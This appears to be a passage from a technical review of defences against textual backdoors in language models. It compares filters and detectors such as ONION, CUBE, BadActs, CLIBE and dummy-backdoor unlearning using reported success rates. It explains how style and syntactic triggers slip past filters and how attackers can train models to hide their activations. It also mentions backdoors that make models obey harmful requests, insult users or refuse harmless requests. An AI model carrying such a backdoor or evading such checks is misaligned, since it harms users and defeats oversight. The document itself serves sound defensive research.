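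The weakest premise behind these attacks is that filters will miss them. An attacker who rewrites hundreds of sentences in the same way makes them resemble one another, and a filter can look for that resemblance instead of odd words.

### Deleting one word at a time

The argument fits ONION best, a filter that Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed to remove triggers from inputs before a model reads them. It relies on the premise that an inserted word makes a text less fluent. The filter measures a text's perplexity p_0 with GPT-2, deletes each word in turn, and measures the perplexity p_i of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

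f_i = p_0 − p_i

ONION scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the sentence's perplexity, and removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a ten-word review has an average negative log-probability of 4 per word, which is a perplexity of about 55. Adding a nonsense word with a negative log-probability of 12 raises the average to 52/11 and the perplexity to about 113, if the other words keep their values. The nonsense word's score is therefore about 58.

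On SST-2, ONION reduced the success of a rare-word attack on BERT from 100% to 38%. It found the trigger word in about three quarters of the poisoned sentences, and the backdoor worked every time the word stayed in. An attack that inserted a fixed sentence still succeeded 75.6% of the time. Deleting "watched" from the inserted sentence "I watched this 3D movie" leaves four words that are still out of place and now ungrammatical, so the perplexity may even rise.

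In 2026, Wei and colleagues tested style triggers against ONION, flagging any text that contained a word with an unusually high score. This flagged 78.5% to 83% of texts with an inserted word and 8% to 10% of those with an inserted sentence. It flagged none of the texts in biblical English, compared with 1.5% to 3% of untouched texts. The informal style was flagged most often of the styles, at up to 11%.

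Wei and colleagues also argue that a simple perplexity limit would remove most texts with inserted words or sentences. They base this on average perplexities, which don't show how many texts a given limit would catch. Texts in their structured style averaged a perplexity of 10.75 on Alpaca, compared with 19.12 for clean texts, so a filter might do better if it also flagged unusually low values.

The attack in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses an emotional style as its trigger. On AG News, it still succeeded on 98.25% to 100% of inputs after ONION had processed them. The Composite Backdoor Attack, which needs several inserted words, succeeded on only 25.75% to 49.63%.

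### Disturbing the input

STRIP and RAP ignore fluency and test how firmly the model holds to its prediction. STRIP makes several copies of an input, changes each copy differently, and checks how much the predicted labels vary. Its premise, as *RAP* (2021) explains, is that changing the rest of a text doesn't affect the label as long as the trigger is still there. If q_k is the share of copies that receive label k, one way to measure the variation is the entropy

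H = −Σ q_k log q_k

If the classifier labels all ten copies positive, the labels have an entropy of 0, which is suspicious. A seven-to-three split has an entropy of 0.61.

RAP adds a single rare word to each text it checks. The defender prepares this word so that adding it to a clean text sharply lowers the probability of the predicted label. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used "cf". RAP assumes that a backdoor makes a prediction unusually hard to shift, so if the probability hardly moves, the text probably contains a trigger.

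Neither premise requires the trigger to be a word. A sentence in biblical style may contain several archaic expressions, some of which could survive the changes. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested all three filters on inputs to BERT models trained on SST-2. The table shows attack success rates, with a clean model's accuracy in the last row.

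| Trigger | No defence | ONION | STRIP | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 20.5% | 94.1% | 91.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 45.9% |
| Syntactic template | 86.1% | 92.7% | 86.4% | 31.6% |
| Style | 77.3% | 82.6% | 78.4% | 52.1% |
| *Accuracy of a clean model* | 91.1% | 86.8% | 91.5% | 45.7% |

ONION made both rewriting attacks (syntax and style) slightly more successful, perhaps because it deleted ordinary words that pointed to the correct label. STRIP also failed against the rare-word trigger, so its failure against syntax and style is no evidence that rewriting hides a trigger better. RAP worked better against the rewriting triggers than against the rare-word trigger, which contradicts the claim that rewriting hides a trigger better. But RAP also rejected so many ordinary texts that it halved a clean model's accuracy.

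### Looking for a crowd

CUBE, which Cui and colleagues introduced in the same paper, searches the training data for groups of similar samples. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its internal vector for each sample.
2. Compress the vectors to ten dimensions and use a clustering algorithm to find dense groups.
3. For each label, keep the largest group, delete everything else, and train a new model on what is left.

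CUBE assumes that the victim model's vectors separate poisoned samples from clean ones and that the poisoned samples are in the minority. A fluent poisoned sentence can still be grouped apart from the clean ones. *Patronus* had found that style transfer gathers texts into a dense cluster, which is the pattern CUBE is designed to detect.

In the original test, Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of SST-2's training samples. They chose the samples regardless of label and gave them all the target label, so about half of the poisoned samples had false labels, making the attack a mixture of dirty-label and clean-label. They also trained models after deleting every poisoned sample, to see how well a perfect filter would do.

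| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Syntactic template | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

Even a perfect filter would leave the syntax attack with a success rate of 32.5%, because a clean model misclassifies many of the rewritten sentences. CUBE achieved about 90% of the possible reduction in success rate for the inserted-sentence attack, three quarters for the syntax attack and all of it for the style attack.

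### The inserted sentence survives

You and Lowd got a very different ranking when they tested clean-label attacks on RoBERTa. They added poisoned samples equal to 5% of SST-2's clean training set. ONION, STRIP and RAP did not lower the success rate of any of the five main attacks by more than about 5 points. The table shows the attacks' success rates against CUBE and against BadActs, a filter that checks the model's activations.

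| Attack | No defence | CUBE | BadActs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7% | 95.2% | 60.9% |
| Syntactic template | 80.6% | 22.0% | 40.5% |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 6.0% | 42.7% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Attribute: old-fashioned diction | 99.7% | 43.5% | 79.5% |
| Attribute: informal language and slang | 97.3% | 38.9% | 71.3% |
| Attribute: short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 32.0% | 44.6% |
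| Attribute: emphasis on 3D technology | 72.0% | 26.0% | 36.4% |
| Attribute: conversational tone | 83.3% | 20.2% | 44.5% |

CUBE had almost no effect on the inserted-sentence attack, the one human readers noticed most often. It nearly eliminated the attacks that used the two broad styles. The syntax attack's remaining 22.0% success rate may reflect little or no backdoor, since Cui and colleagues measured a higher rate after removing every poisoned sample.

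The labels probably explain much of this reversal. When the label is correct, the model doesn't need to rely much on the inserted sentence, so the review's vector can stay among those of ordinary positive reviews. A false label makes the model rely on the trigger, which sets the sample apart. Using a language model to rewrite every word in biblical English does the same, even when the label is correct.

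Results for another filter, BKI, support this explanation. BKI looks for influential keywords in the training data and deletes the samples that contain them. It cut the inserted sentence's success rate to 33.6% in Cui and colleagues' test with mixed labels, but left it at 98.9% in You and Lowd's clean-label test. The two studies also used different victim models and numbers of poisoned samples, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference. A developer could still catch this attack by searching for repeated strings.

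Attacks using single attributes still succeeded on between 20.2% and 43.5% of triggered inputs, far more than attacks using the broad styles those attributes came from. Single attributes change less of the text, so more of the poisoned samples presumably stay among the clean ones. The attacker doesn't need many poisoned samples to get past the filter, because You and Lowd's attribute attacks often succeeded more than 90% of the time with only 1% poisoned data. The figures are averages over five runs, so 43.5% could mean a weakened backdoor in every run, or an intact one in two runs and almost none in the other three.

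The other two methods take attributes from LISA or have a language model invent them. Attacks using these attributes had success rates of 18.7% to 60.8% after filtering with CUBE. For one LISA attribute, the attack worked slightly better with the filter than without it.

The reversal is much weaker on AG News, where CUBE reduced the attack success rate from 99.2% to 37.0% for the inserted sentence, from 99.3% to 29.6% for syntax, and from 100% to 11.1% for biblical style. The attacker had added 5,400 poisoned samples instead of 346, which may have made the group easier to find. On the blog data, every attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time after CUBE, but the victim model's accuracy on clean text was also barely above 50%.

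CUBE also struggles when there are very few poisoned samples. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* tested dirty-label attacks with 0.3% of SST-2 poisoned, or about 21 sentences. CUBE lowered the success rate of a style attack that uses a language model only from 85.1% to 82.3%, and that of StyleBkd from 27.3% to 21.7%. So few sentences may not form a recognisable cluster, however similar they are.

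Models that write replies present another difficulty, because they have no short list of labels within which to look for the largest group. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on Vicuna-7B and a set of questions and answers called WebQA. It reports negative silhouette scores. For one sample, the silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

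where a is the average distance to samples in its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A negative average means that the samples tend to be closer to another group than to their own. CUBE mistook many clean samples for poisoned ones, and even inserted triggers were hard for it to separate.

### Checking activations

*BadActs* (2024) defends a model while it is in use. It assumes that some neurons, the individual units of the network, produce different activations, or outputs, when a backdoor is active, whatever form the trigger takes. The defender records the usual range of each neuron's activation on clean texts. If a neuron's activation normally stays between 0.2 and 0.9 but reaches 3.1 on a new input, BadActs pulls it back towards the normal range before the model makes its prediction.

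This premise concerns how the model responds to the trigger and should apply equally to words, syntax and style. In You and Lowd's test on SST-2, BadActs weakened all the attacks but defeated few of them, and it lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 9 points. It worked much better on AG News, where it cut the attack success rate to 1.8% for the inserted sentence, 8.6% for biblical style and 25.9% for syntax, and reduced clean accuracy by about 3 points. On the blog data, it had almost no effect on four of the five attacks.

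*BadActs* also tests its defence against an attacker who trains the model to keep its activations on triggered inputs close to normal. This training brought the activations closer overall, but some neurons stayed far from their usual range, and the defence became only moderately less effective.

### Disrupting the trigger during training

Shen, Jiang and colleagues proposed a defence called Trigger Breaker in the paper that introduced the success-rate difference. It changes how the victim model learns from all samples, rather than trying to identify the poisoned ones. The premise is that a rewriting trigger depends on a precise pattern that mixing and shuffling can disturb.

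Mixing blends the internal vectors of two training samples:

h = a h_i + (1 − a) h_j

The mixing weight a lies between 0 and 1. Mixup, the technique behind this step, blends the labels in the same proportion. Blending a poisoned review with an ordinary one dilutes both the trigger and its label, so the model seldom trains on the full trigger paired with the pure target label.

Shuffling puts the words of a sentence in random order. This destroys a syntactic template, such as an opening subordinate clause. It should work less well against a style that depends on vocabulary, since words like "thereof" and "lord" remain. Shuffling also removes word-order information that the model may need, for example to work out what "not" refers to.

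Shen, Jiang and colleagues report that Trigger Breaker protected models against syntactic and style triggers significantly better than earlier defences. The benefit for style triggers is hard to judge because their clean-model baselines are doubtful. Those baselines imply that style attacks could still succeed about 80% of the time on a model with no backdoor.

### Tracing an output to trusted examples

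Filters that use a model's internal vectors can fail when the attacker controls training, because the attacker can make triggered and clean inputs produce similar vectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether a model's output depends on the same weights as its behaviour on examples that the defender trusts.

The method changes the model's weights slightly, many times over, and records the loss on each trusted example z_i after each change. It also records the loss on the new input x, using the model's original answer ŷ as if it were correct. The score is the average correlation between these series of losses:

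score(x) = (1/n) Σ corr[ℓ(z_i; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

If the model handles x normally, weight changes that worsen its performance on trusted examples should tend to worsen it on x too. A low score suggests that some other mechanism produced the answer.

Keenan and colleagues explain this with the slopes of the losses. Let g and g′ be the slopes for two inputs with respect to all the weights, and let Σ_w be the covariance matrix of the random weight changes. The covariance of the two losses is then approximately gᵀ Σ_w g′. To stay hidden, a backdoor has to rely mostly on weight changes that don't affect clean predictions. The slopes for poisoned inputs therefore have little in common with those for trusted examples, and the covariance is small. This separation is imperfect in real networks, so the method tests for weak correlation rather than none.

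Detection scores here are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. For a fixed tag that made Gemma 2 2B reply with a hostile sentence, the method scored 0.999 to 1.000. Four detectors based on internal vectors scored 0.943 to 0.972 once the model had learned the backdoor well, so this trigger was easy for all of them to detect.

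The contextual trigger was much harder to detect. Each input contained a short biography and a request, and the backdoor activated if the biography described a software engineer. No particular word had to appear, and nothing in the text was out of place. Functional attribution scored 0.982, while the other four detectors scored between 0.454 and 0.761. On a model trained to disguise its internal vectors, functional attribution scored 1.000 and the others scored between 0.365 and 0.910.

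The software engineer is a topic trigger, so these results show that a filter can detect a backdoor even when the input contains no local anomaly and has not been edited. Keenan and colleagues did not test syntactic or style triggers. Style triggers might be harder to detect if the model uses many of the same mechanisms to process biblical English and to recognise the trigger. The scores also cover only clean inputs that got normal replies and triggered inputs that got the hostile sentence.

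### False alarms and requirements

A filter with an AUROC close to 1 can still raise many false alarms for each trigger it catches when triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, a filter that catches every trigger but also flags 5% of clean inputs raises about 500 false alarms per trigger. *RAP* sets its thresholds to allow false alarms on 0.5% to 5% of clean training samples. Even at 0.5%, there would be about 50 false alarms per trigger in this example.

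The harm from flagging a clean text depends on what happens to the text next. Rejecting a customer's support ticket is more serious than deleting a word or a training sample. ONION removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence in its original test, and accuracy fell by about one point. CUBE can delete some clean training samples, but in You and Lowd's test on SST-2 it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

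Average accuracy can also fail to show which writers a filter harms. CUBE keeps only the largest group for each label, so it may delete a small group of honest reviews in a regional dialect along with the poisoned ones. If the attacker uses African American Vernacular English as the trigger, removing everything that resembles the poisoned samples would remove the dialect from the training data.

The filters also differ in what the defender must have.

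| Defence | Where it acts | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Usually inputs | A separate language model and clean texts to set the threshold |
| STRIP | Usually inputs | Several predictions per input and clean texts to set the threshold |
| RAP | Usually inputs | A specially prepared word and clean texts to set the threshold |
| CUBE | Training data | The whole training set and enough computing power to train twice |
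| BadActs | Activations during use | Access to the model's internals and clean texts |
| Trigger Breaker | Training | Control over how the model learns |
| Functional attribution | Inputs | The model's weights, trusted examples and many extra calculations |

Trusted examples may be hard to obtain, because the defender has to trust how the model processes them as well as its answers. Keenan and colleagues found that detection worsened only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. To limit computation, they suggest first running a detector that takes little compute, then checking only the inputs it flags.

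A customer who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, so she can't use CUBE or Trigger Breaker. Someone who can reach the model only through a company's website also can't use BadActs or functional attribution, because both require access to the neural network itself.

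## Finding or removing the backdoor in the trained model

A customer who has a trained classifier but no triggered inputs can look for signs of a backdoor in the model, or train it further to try to remove one she hasn't found.

### Searching for a trigger string

If the trigger is a fixed word or phrase, the customer can search for a string s that makes the model give many different texts the same label y*:

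minimise −(1/N) Σ log p(y* | x_i with s added)

PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger by adjusting the probability that each vocabulary word belongs to it. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested PICCOLO on BERT sentiment classifiers. It identified 95% of the models with a single-word trigger and 70% of those with a long phrase as the trigger, and it wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean models.

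Such searches are less reliable for models that write text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a public competition in which such searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers in Pythia, a small language model. Sampling sentences at random did about as well.

A trigger that is a style or a sentence structure has no single string to recover. When Zeng and colleagues applied the two programs to syntactic backdoors, the recovered words changed most labels only on certain sets of test texts, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to choose.

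Some rewriting triggers do leave words that a detector can use. DBS identified all 40 RoBERTa models with a style backdoor on SST-2, without false alarms, but only one of 40 on Yelp. The style-transfer software may have favoured particular words in the short SST-2 sentences.

### Changing the weights instead of the text

CLIBE changes the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger string. It assumes that a backdoored model contains neurons that produce the target label when the trigger appears, so a small change to the weights should activate those neurons without the trigger.

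Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified network. Let m be the average vector of texts outside the target class, v the shift that the trigger causes, and w the weights of a model that has learned to respond to that shift. If v is small and orthogonal to m, there are nearby weights w′ of the same length for which

w′·m = w·(m + v)

The altered model therefore responds to an ordinary text as the original responded to a triggered one. If v is a tenth as long as m, changing the weights by about a tenth is enough. *Patronus* found that biblical English moves texts a long way, so the assumption that v is small suits a subtler trigger better.

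For each pair of labels, such as "negative" and "positive", CLIBE takes four steps:

1. Collect up to 500 texts that the model confidently labels negative.
2. Change the weights of one attention layer, within a fixed limit, to make the model label up to 80 of these texts positive.
3. Run the altered model on the remaining texts and subtract the highest score of any other label from the score for "positive".
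4. Measure how widely these differences vary.

In a backdoored model, the change should carry over to the remaining texts and give them all similar scores. CLIBE sorts the differences into intervals and calculates the entropy, which is low when most of the differences fall into a few intervals. It treats an entropy below 2.0 for any pair of labels as a sign of a backdoor. In one comparison of toxicity classifiers, the entropy was 1.11 for a model with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean model.

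The table shows the share of backdoored models that CLIBE and DBS identified, averaged over four datasets. Each figure covers 160 models, all trained with 10% of the training samples poisoned. The first trigger is a continuation that a language model writes for each text, so its wording varies.

| Trigger | CLIBE, BERT | DBS, BERT | CLIBE, RoBERTa | DBS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated continuation | 96.9% | 58.8% | 97.5% | 76.9% |
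| Style | 98.1% | 22.5% | 91.9% | 27.5% |
| Syntactic template | 87.5% | 16.9% | 90.6% | 23.8% |

CLIBE raised false alarms on 3% to 4% of clean models on average. If anything, the comparison favours DBS, because the researchers tuned its threshold on the test results and kept CLIBE's fixed. Changing the weights was essential, because without that step the same measurement identified only 2.5% of the style backdoors and 7.5% of the syntactic ones in BERT news classifiers, no more than its false alarm rates.

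Syntactic backdoors were the hardest to detect. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of explicit linguistic features in style triggers. The difference between style and syntactic backdoors was largest for those that work on only one class of input, such as sports news. Among BERT models with such backdoors, CLIBE identified 95.8% of those with a style trigger but only 58.3% of those with a syntactic one. PICCOLO identified 54.2% of the syntactic ones, almost as many as CLIBE.

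Attackers who trained models to evade CLIBE had little success with style backdoors, but they reduced its average detection rate for syntactic backdoors to just over 70%. Zeng and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only with generated continuations. At a 1% poisoning rate, CLIBE still identified 80% of the backdoored models.

Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and CLIBE flagged three. Two made few mistakes on triggered text and were probably false alarms. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of the test comments that ended with a generated continuation. They suspect a backdoor, but the errors don't prove that anyone planted one, because a harmless continuation might also mislead a clean classifier. They report no results from a clean classifier on these comments.

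### Pruning attention heads

If a scan suggests a backdoor, the customer may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. One approach is to remove attention heads that contribute little on clean text, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* compares six ways of choosing the heads. The method that worked best against syntactic triggers measures how strongly the error on clean text depends on each head's weights, removes the least important heads until accuracy falls below 85%, and then fine-tunes the remaining model.

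The researchers tested BERT models with Hidden Killer and StyleBkd backdoors on SST-2 and measured the share of triggered negative sentences that the models still labelled positive.

| Defence | Hidden Killer | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Best pruning method for each attack | 31.71% | 28.11% |

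Pruning beat ordinary fine-tuning, but a higher learning rate accounts for nearly all the gain. The remaining differences of 1.64 and 0.11 points are smaller than the variation the researchers report for the higher learning rate.

They give no clean-model baseline either, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor survived. If the clean-model rates that He, Shen and their colleagues measured for the syntactic template apply here, ordinary errors account for more than half of the 31.71%.

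### Different triggers, similar internal changes

Pruning assumes that the backdoor occupies parts of the model that clean text hardly uses. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues instead looked for internal changes that different backdoors share. They trained pairs of backdoors into language models, where each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and measured the average change each trigger made to the model's internal vectors at each layer.

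From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same type changed the vectors in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.8 to 1.0. The cosine between an inserted word and a style or syntactic template was still 0.6 to 0.8. Similarity varied more in the early layers, as one would expect if those layers process the wording and later layers prepare the reply.

The directions might be similar only because the replies are similar. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues compared two inserted triggers with a suffix that makes a model comply without a backdoor. On 16 requests where all three produced replies with nearly the same meaning, the directions for the two backdoors were more similar to each other than either was to the direction for the suffix. They did not run this check on style or syntactic triggers.

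In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for changes shared across backdoors. These networks represent a model's internal vector with a few active features from a list of thousands. The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and its clean original, then ranked the features by how much their activity differed. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors.

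These features also affected backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one of them reduced the success rate by 96% for a sentiment backdoor, by 79% for one that made the model give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, and by 44% for one that made the model refuse harmless requests.

The same approach was less successful at detecting triggers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from a single jailbreak backdoor, then used it unchanged on other backdoors. Its AUROC across six models ranged from 0.601, not far above guessing, to 0.807. On Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.662, while a general probe for misaligned behaviour scored 0.698. The best single feature scored 0.697 to 0.868, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature that was.

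These results cover only inserted triggers, such as code words, passwords and a line stating the user's country. The classifier also needs a triggered prompt before it can flag anything, so it can't detect a backdoor from the model alone.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, which raises another doubt about the comparison with the original model. Khilar found that two unrelated clean fine-tunings of the same model affected the vocabulary in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of the shared features might therefore reflect fine-tuning in general, but if so, suppressing them would be less likely to weaken the backdoors as much as it did.

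### Planting a known backdoor to remove a hidden one

Iwahana and colleagues use the similarity between backdoors to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender first trains a dummy backdoor into the suspect model, with a nonsense word as its trigger and the same harmful behaviour as the suspected backdoor. She then trains the model to refuse harmful requests containing that word. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, unlearning the dummy should also disable the hidden one.

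They tested this on models with each type of backdoor. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse when given 99 harmful requests that contained a trigger.

| Hidden trigger | No defence | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Syntactic template | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

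BEEAR searches for a change to the model's internal vectors that produces harmful replies, then trains the model to resist that change. Against the random string, it also reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method reduced the success rate of every hidden trigger to about 3% or less on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. It left Llama about as helpful as before but lowered Mistral-7B's helpfulness score from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

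Style was the most persistent trigger under every defence, but the backdoor may not be the only reason. The researchers later used biblical English as the dummy trigger and measured its effect before training it into the models. At that point, the models' only backdoor responded to a random string, but they still did not refuse 77% to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in biblical English, compared with 4% to 14% of harmful requests without any trigger.

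Shakespearean English might have a similar effect without a backdoor, so the 92.9% may exaggerate the backdoor's strength. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for keywords, so if a request was too garbled to be harmful, an answer to it would still count as a successful attack. The fall to 7.1% still helps the model's owner, but it is weaker evidence that the two backdoors share a mechanism, because the training may also have fixed an ordinary weakness.

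A test with a different behaviour avoids much of this problem. The backdoor made Mistral-7B begin its replies to harmless requests with an insult, which the model almost never did without the trigger. The dummy method reduced the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 0% for the style trigger and from 96% to 3% for the syntax trigger.

### Reading an inserted phrase from the weights

In November 2026, Khilar showed that when the trigger is an inserted phrase, the suspect model's weights can reveal part of it, so a defender may not need to run the model. The method requires the original model the suspect was fine-tuned from and a few harmless fine-tuned versions for comparison.

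Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean one, and let x_k be the internal vector of token k. The length of ΔW x_k shows how much the change affects that token. Khilar averages this length over related matrices to get σ(k) and compares it with the values for pairs of clean models, whose mean is μ(k) and standard deviation s(k):

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

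The method calculates this score at several early layers and reports the token with the highest score. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it identified "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. In a separate test of three backdoors, it found all three triggers with the comparison to clean models and none without it.

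A defender who knows the token can delete it from every prompt, which reduced the average success rate of six backdoors from 100% to 5%.

All of these triggers were inserted phrases. The method ranks single tokens, so it can't directly identify a style or a sentence structure, but it might find a word that the rewriting often introduces, such as CARA's "waitress" or the biblical "thereof". A syntactic template would probably be harder to find because its opening clause often begins with a common word such as "when" or "if", and Khilar notes that the method works least well on common tokens. The method also ignores punctuation and words of fewer than three letters, so it can't find "if" or the comma after the clause.

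One could adapt the method by replacing the token's vector with the average difference between biblical sentences and their plain versions:

||ΔW (x_biblical − x_plain)||

A high value compared with clean models would suggest that the trigger is biblical English. But the defender would have to think of testing for that style first, because there is no complete list of styles to work through, as there is with the tokens in a vocabulary.

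Even for inserted phrases, the evidence is limited to models with at most 0.5 billion parameters and one artificial task about capital cities. Attackers who know the formula can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

### Knowing which response to look for

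Backdoors triggered by rewriting a sentence are not consistently harder to detect than those triggered by inserted words or phrases, although the triggers themselves are harder to identify. On BERT models trained on SST-2, CLIBE identified every style backdoor and 75% of the syntactic ones. When it also used PICCOLO's word search, it identified 95% of single-word backdoors and 80% of long-phrase ones. The false alarm rate was 2.5% in all four cases.

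CLIBE can do this because a classifier has few possible responses. Two labels allow only two switches from one label to another, and four labels allow 12, so a program can try them all. A model that writes text could give almost any reply. Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to such models by looking only for toxic replies, and it identified 80% to 100% of the backdoored models. All of those backdoors were triggered by inserted words or phrases. In the slides for their conference talk on *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that backdoors which always produce a particular sequence of words remain difficult to detect.

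The dummy method also depends on correctly guessing the hidden backdoor's response. Iwahana and colleagues tried to remove a jailbreak backdoor with a dummy that produced insults. Both used inserted triggers. The hidden backdoor's success rate fell from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, but rose slightly on Mistral, from 82.8% to 83.8%. They suggest planting several dummies with different behaviours when the attacker's aim is unknown, although this would take more computation and might make the model less useful.
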